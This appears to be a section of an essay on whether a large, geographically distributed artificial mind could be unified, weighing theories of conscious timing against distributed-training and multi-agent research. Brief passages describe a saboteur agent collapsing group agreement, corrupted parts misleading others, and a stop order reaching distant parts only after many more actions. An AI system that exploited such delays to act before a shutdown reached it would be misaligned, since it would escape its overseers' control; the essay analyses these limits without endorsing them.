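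Dennett and Kinsbourne's multiple drafts account implies that the events underlying a unified moment need not be simultaneous, because the brain can represent a colour and a movement as simultaneous without processing them at the same time. If so, the unity of a moment is a feature of what the brain represents, and the timing of the underlying events matters only if information arrives too late to affect a response. To answer this objection, a defender of Chord has to show that experience depends on the physical timing itself.

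Bennett cites three findings. In masking experiments, awareness of an image is associated with brief long-range gamma synchrony, even when local gamma activity is similar for seen and unseen images. This fits simultaneity best, although it is a correlation, and slow synchrony increases under propofol while consciousness disappears. The other two findings are that activity evoked by magnetic pulses fails to spread in deep sleep, and the scores on the perturbational complexity index. Both support exchange rather than simultaneity because they concern responses that develop from area to area over time.

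Special relativity also complicates the idea of one instant on a planetary scale, because observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous. For two computers 10,000 km apart, an observer on the ground and one in low orbit could disagree by about 0.8 µs, or 800 ticks of a 1 ns clock. Bennett could use the ground as the standard, and the disagreement hardly matters for ingredients that last milliseconds. But if a machine's ingredients last only a few ticks, whether it had a conscious moment would depend on the choice of standard.

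Bennett's strongest reply is that if Arpeggio only requires each ingredient to occur at some time, and nothing fixes the ingredients or the length of the window, then almost anything could count as conscious, including a river, a galaxy or an old rock. That is a good reason to want a stricter condition, but simultaneity may not be the right one, because a rock meets both parts of Chord. Its crystals keep their arrangement for ages, so its ingredients are true together, and vibrations pass back and forth between them in well under a second. Bennett's theory excludes the rock by also requiring that a conscious system be able to tell the effects of its own actions from other events. That requirement works equally well with Arpeggio.

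A middle position requires a mind's parts to exchange signals within a given time window, but doesn't require them to be active simultaneously. This rules out a unified mind the size of a galaxy on any human timescale, since its parts couldn't exchange signals in time. The size limit still holds, because its derivation uses only the round trips and the top signal speed. Someone could therefore accept that a mind has a maximum size for a given window and still think that a serial computer could be conscious.

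### What would prove the limit wrong

Bennett lists three results that would count against his assumptions. One would be a recording in which all the ingredients occur within a window but never all at the same instant, while a marker of unity, such as a person's report, still indicates a single moment. Requiring simultaneity would then be wrong for that marker. The merged verniers look like a promising case because people see one figure although the two never appeared together. But the brain's traces of them may have overlapped, so researchers would need to record neural activity and decide beforehand what counts as an ingredient.

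A unified moment that spans too great a distance would also count against the limit. To look for one, researchers would estimate the distance, signal speed (v) and window (θ) for a marker of unity, then check whether the distance exceeds κ*v*θ. Too low an estimate of speed would make the limit look broken when it isn't, so Bennett uses a value near the top of the measured speeds. In 2,500 simulated tests of a system exactly at the limit, his method never wrongly rejected it. However, he says that a real violation could mean either that the exchange requirement is false or that the marker did not indicate a unified moment. A defender of the requirement could always say the marker was wrong, unless researchers had agreed on it in advance.

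The last test is well suited to machines. Engineers would keep the same computers in the same places and change only the network. Switching from direct links to a hub, for example, should double the largest distance at which the system stays integrated, because κ doubles. If the distance does not change, the formula is wrong. Integration shouldn't be measured just by counting finished exchanges, because the result would then follow from the definition. Engineers could instead give information to one computer and check whether it can guide a response at any other before a deadline. With five computers in a row, this would also show whether more intermediate stops allow a larger unified system.

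## Where the comparison between brains and artificial minds fails

Calculating limits from distance, signal speed and step length treats a machine as a brain with faster parts, but machines also differ from brains in other ways. Some of these differences would make a large artificial mind easier to unify than a comparison with brains would imply, some would make it harder, and a few have unclear effects.

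### More capacity at the same delay

A link's bandwidth is how much information it can carry each second, whatever its delay. If the corpus callosum has 200 million axons and each carries about 10 bits a second, its bandwidth is about 2 gigabits (billion bits) per second. The 10-bit figure is a guess, and a rate anywhere from 1 to 100 bits a second per axon would give 0.2 to 20 gigabits per second.

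Data centres can train a language model together over ordinary links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained one at sites in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each site trained its own copy of the model on different data, and a central program regularly merged the copies. In the team's simulation, the conventional method, which keeps all the copies in step, needed 198 gigabits per second across eight data centres. Engineers can add fibre between data centres without lengthening the path, whereas extra axons make a brain larger and its delays longer.

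High bandwidth allows each message to carry more information. Suppose one part of a language model sends another a vector of 10,000 numbers, at 16 bits each. A link of 5 gigabits per second transmits it in 32 µs, so it could send about 3,000 such vectors in the 100 ms that a signal takes to reach the other side of the Earth.

Bandwidth can replace round trips only when the sender can guess what the receiver will need. If a task takes seven questions and each depends on the previous answer, yes-or-no answers allow 128 possible sequences, which one site could work out and send all at once. With ten possible answers to each question, there are 10 million. More bandwidth therefore makes unity easier only for exchanges with few possible outcomes. Engineers could test this by widening the link between two halves of a system while keeping its delay constant. The wider link should speed up tasks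 with predictable questions but not tasks with long chains of unpredictable ones.

### Copies that agree without messages

No two brains are identical, but two computers can run identical copies of a program. If the copies receive the same input and compute in exactly the same way, they reach the same decision without communicating, however far apart they are.

In practice, identical programs often give different answers. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked a language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always having it choose the most probable next token. There were 80 distinct answers among the 1,000. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly,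 and the order depends on how many requests a server handles together. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small differences matter more in models that reason at length, because rounding errors in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. Exact agreement also slows the software, by about 34% according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

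Even perfect copies of an artificial mind can only be expected to agree when they have the same information. If a copy in Tokyo detects a fire, the copy in London cannot know until a message arrives, although it can predict what the Tokyo copy would do in a fire. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) suggests that an agent could respond faster to distant events by placing copies there in advance and exchanging predictions with them. He argues that this has limits, because copies that decide together from shared experience still have to send that experience to each other.

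Copies that cannot exchange messages may still make the same choice if one option stands out to all of them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 20 models and compared them with people. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family coordinated best. More reasoning did not help. But when players had to choose the same prize from a list of five, two people matched about 87% of the time, mostly on money, and two models matched about 54% of the time, often on chocolate.

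Copies that start with different information can fail to agree even when they exchange messages. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number and up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. All the agents in a group ran the same model, and none had a reason to prefer any number. The groups reached a valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs, and groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. A simple program could solve the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number it received. Messages in the simulation always arrived on time, so delay did not cause the failures. The models were small, and stronger ones may do better.

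Copies of an artificial mind can therefore stay unified more easily when they face the same situation, an advantage that a brain's two hemispheres cannot have. Engineers could measure how far this advantage extends by cutting the link between two copies and giving them increasingly different inputs. If copying can replace exchanging messages, the copies should keep making the same decisions when the differences are irrelevant to the choice.

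### State that can be paused, dated and merged

A machine can also stop while it waits. Suppose an artificial mind with parts on opposite sides of the Earth needs one crossing for every word it produces. If each part works for 50 ms and then pauses for 100 ms until the signals arrive, the mind produces the same words as it would in one building but takes three times as long. The delay would make it slower without making it less unified. A brain cannot do this, because its neurons' activity fades or changes while a signal is on its way. One objection is that the outside world does not pause, so the machine would still miss deadlines.

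Computers can also date their messages, which neurons apparently cannot. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper on Google's method, explains that every message carries a list of how many steps each part had completed, according to the sender's latest information. The system can also save a consistent snapshot. In the standard method, each part records its own state, and the parts together account for the messages still in transit. The parts can record at different moments, but the snapshot never includes a message's arrival without its sending. A machine can therefore have a coherent record of its whole state even if its parts have no common present moment.

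A bigger difference is that copies of a model can be merged, while two people cannot combine what they learned this way. In the same paper, eight copies of a model were each trained on different data, and a central program merged each part of the model once every 24 steps. The merged model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for a conventionally trained model.

However, the experiment merged what the copies had learned, which is closer to memory consolidation in sleep than to a shared moment of awareness. Merging also depends on the copies staying similar. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that simply synchronising less often lets the copies diverge and severely degrades training. Engineers may not be able to merge two running conversations at all. They could test this by having two copies each read half of a detective story, merging the copies' internal states,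 and asking a question that requires both halves. If the merged system does no better than two copies that exchange written summaries, merging adds nothing to shared awareness.

Engineers can also choose how long the parts work between exchanges:

share of time spent computing = *H* × step time ÷ (*H* × step time + exchange time)

Here *H* is the number of steps between exchanges. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, machines that synchronise over the Internet after every step spend 6.25% of their time computing. Synchronising every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, raises this to more than 97%. These figures fit a step of 4 seconds and an exchange of 60 seconds. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval during training.

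A brain has much less choice over its timing than a machine does, because its axons and synapses set most of it. But a longer interval between synchronizations only makes the machine more efficient. During a 33-minute interval, no copy has access to what the others are learning, so being able to choose the interval makes slow cooperation easier but doesn't help the copies act together quickly.

### Delays that vary and links that fail

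An axon's delay depends mostly on its length, width and myelin, which change little from one second to the next. Development may even equalise some delays, as it seems to for the fibres from the thalamus. On a computer network, traffic changes the delay from moment to moment, and a link can fail completely.

Waiting briefly before merging can make up for uneven speeds. Google's researchers ran eight copies of a model on two generations of chips, the slowest 18% behind the fastest, and added further random variation. They compared three rules for when to merge:

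| Rule | Time spent computing | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight copies | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one copy is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait up to one more step after the first copy | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting briefly for messages works like the brain's integration window. A system can also hide variation in delay by holding every message until the longest usual delay has passed, but then it is always as slow as its slowest link.

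A failed link is harder to deal with, because a part that receives no messages cannot tell whether the other side has failed or is only slow. Takahashi cites two results from computer science. The CAP theorem states that when a network splits, its parts cannot both keep their information consistent and continue to answer every request. The FLP impossibility result shows that when messages can take arbitrarily long, agreement in finite time cannot be guaranteed if even one part might fail. Takahashi notes that systems can usually avoid these problems by waiting for the failed part to recover, and concludes that the theorems limit the response speed a distributed system can guarantee.

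Split-brain patients keep responding, but their responses can be inconsistent. An engineer could instead build a machine whose parts stop when they lose contact with each other, which would keep it consistent but leave it unable to act.

Unreliable links therefore make a large artificial mind harder to unify than a brain with the same average delay. Engineers could measure how much harder by comparing two versions of a system, one with a steady delay of 100 ms and one whose links sometimes fail and have delays that vary around that average. If the second version shares information across its parts before each deadline as well as the first does, unreliability matters less than the theorems suggest.

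### Parts that others can change

A machine can gain and lose parts while it runs, whereas nobody can add another hemisphere to a brain. In one Google test, the number of copies of the model rose from four to as many as 16 when extra computers were available, and training finished in 62% of the usual time. New copies took their state from existing ones. Growth can therefore be simple for a machine, provided that each addition is a faithful copy.

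Outsiders can also alter a part or take it over. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the classical requirements for exact agreement when some parts misbehave:

number of parts ≥ 3*B* + 1

rounds of messages ≥ *B* + 1

where *B* is the number of misbehaving parts. Sixteen sites can therefore tolerate five corrupted ones, but they need at least six rounds. If each round takes 100 ms, agreement takes at least 600 ms. Digital signatures relax the first requirement but not the second. The paper also reports that groups of language models can fail to agree even when they easily meet the first requirement. In the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, a single saboteur among eight honest agents was enough to make success collapse.

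A corrupted part of an artificial mind can make unity harder by sending the other parts false information. The brain has no close equivalent, since even a damaged hemisphere does not try to mislead the other. Engineers could corrupt one site at a time in a real system and record how long the others take to reach a joint decision. If the time barely rises, checking for corrupted parts delays decisions less than the theory implies.

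### Fast parts that drift apart

A planet-sized machine goes through so many clock ticks while a signal crosses it that its parts have plenty of time to diverge. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that copies of a model in training increasingly disagree during their local steps, until synchronisation resets the disagreement to zero. If the copies' changes are random and unrelated, the gap grows with the square root of the number of steps, so merging every 2,400 steps lets ten times as much disagreement build up as merging every 24.

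Another problem for agents that exchange text is that the meaning of their messages can shift over several rounds even though no single message contains an obvious error, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five copies of one model 20 linked programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median run failed four tests and was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided the work themselves, the median run failed 19 tests and was slower than a single agent. Acting on outdated information, agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready. Being identical does not help, because copies with the same information are likely to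 choose the same task. They need different roles, which someone can assign beforehand.

The number of clock ticks probably doesn't matter, though. Language models in ordinary use do not change their weights while they answer, so copies drift apart only as they read and write different things. Engineers could test this by running the same team of copies on faster chips while keeping the amount of text between exchanges constant. If the copies conflict just as much as before, drift depends on how much new information each one takes in, and latency ratios measured in clock ticks overstate the difficulty of keeping the copies unified.

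### What a single body contributes

A person has one mouth and one pair of eyes, and cannot walk in two directions at once. The brain's parts must therefore settle on one action even if they conflict, and its consequences affect them all. Some of a brain's unity may come from having one body rather than from its internal connections. For example, eye movements help split-brain patients seem ordinary.

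Lagarde and Bouisset conjecture that the body helps set the brain's "now". Touching an object, shifting balance or catching oneself before a fall would each mark a moment that the whole network can use. They have little evidence for this. They predicted that an electrical current that disturbs the sense of balance would also disturb rhythmic finger movements, but a version of the experiment with six volunteers and no external beat showed no significant effect. They also acknowledge that the current might interfere with attention or other processes instead.

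An artificial mind need not have one body. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a single chip can process several conversations at once, and that different machines can handle successive stages of one conversation. Nothing forces these conversations to be consistent with each other. If having one body creates much of a person's unity, a machine that acts through thousands of outlets will be harder to unify than its internal links suggest. The best reply is that designers could build in a similar constraint, for example by letting only one part act at a time. They could test whether this works by running the same system with one shared outlet and then with many, and counting how often its actions conflict.

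People's reports may also make the brain look more unified than it is, as the misplaced confidence of the split-brain patient DDC suggests. If most people's sense of a unified scene is similarly unreliable, an artificial mind would need less unity to match a brain than those reports imply.

A machine's own reports are even weaker evidence. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) warns that systems trained on human text may imitate signs of consciousness without having it. Researchers could give different facts to two parts of a system, cut the link between them, and ask each part whether it has access to everything the system knows. If the parts say yes as confidently as they did before the cut, the system's claims to be one mind are not evidence that it is one.

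### Shared goals need much less contact

Delay affects some kinds of unity much more than others. On most of the theories discussed so far, shared awareness requires parts to influence each other within a moment. Joint action requires them to do so before a deadline. A shared goal only has to reach every part before it next changes. If a goal lasts a day, a 100 ms delay is about a millionth of that time.

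The number of minds in a system can therefore depend on which kind of unity one counts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) counts each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as an AI agent, so a thousand copies that pursue one plan might be a single agent. *When Should We Protect AI?* treats each running copy as a separate subject, although copies that share information might form a larger whole. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes six candidates for an AI's self, including its weights, a single running instance, a collective and a character. All these answers can be useful, because assigning legal responsibility and explaining experience require counting different things.

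The agents in the programming teams shared a goal and still overwrote each other's work, so shared goals do not guarantee good joint action. Agents that communicate quickly can also have different goals. *How to Count AIs* imagines an agent that receives new weights, instructions and context over time. Two copies that received different changes could end up with different goals, even if they ran in the same building.

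The exception is a goal that has to change quickly. If someone orders a planet-wide system to stop, the order can take up to 100 ms to reach a part of it, and a part that acts once every millisecond could act 100 more times before the order arrives. A system that spans such distances needs limits on what each part may do before it receives signals from the others.

Researchers could test this distinction by giving one team of AI agents a long project and raising the communication delay between them from a millisecond to an hour. Tasks that need quick replies should start to fail at delays well under a second. The agents' plans should stay compatible until the delay is nearly as long as the time between changes of plan. If the plans diverge much sooner, shared goals depend on fast communication more than this argument implies.
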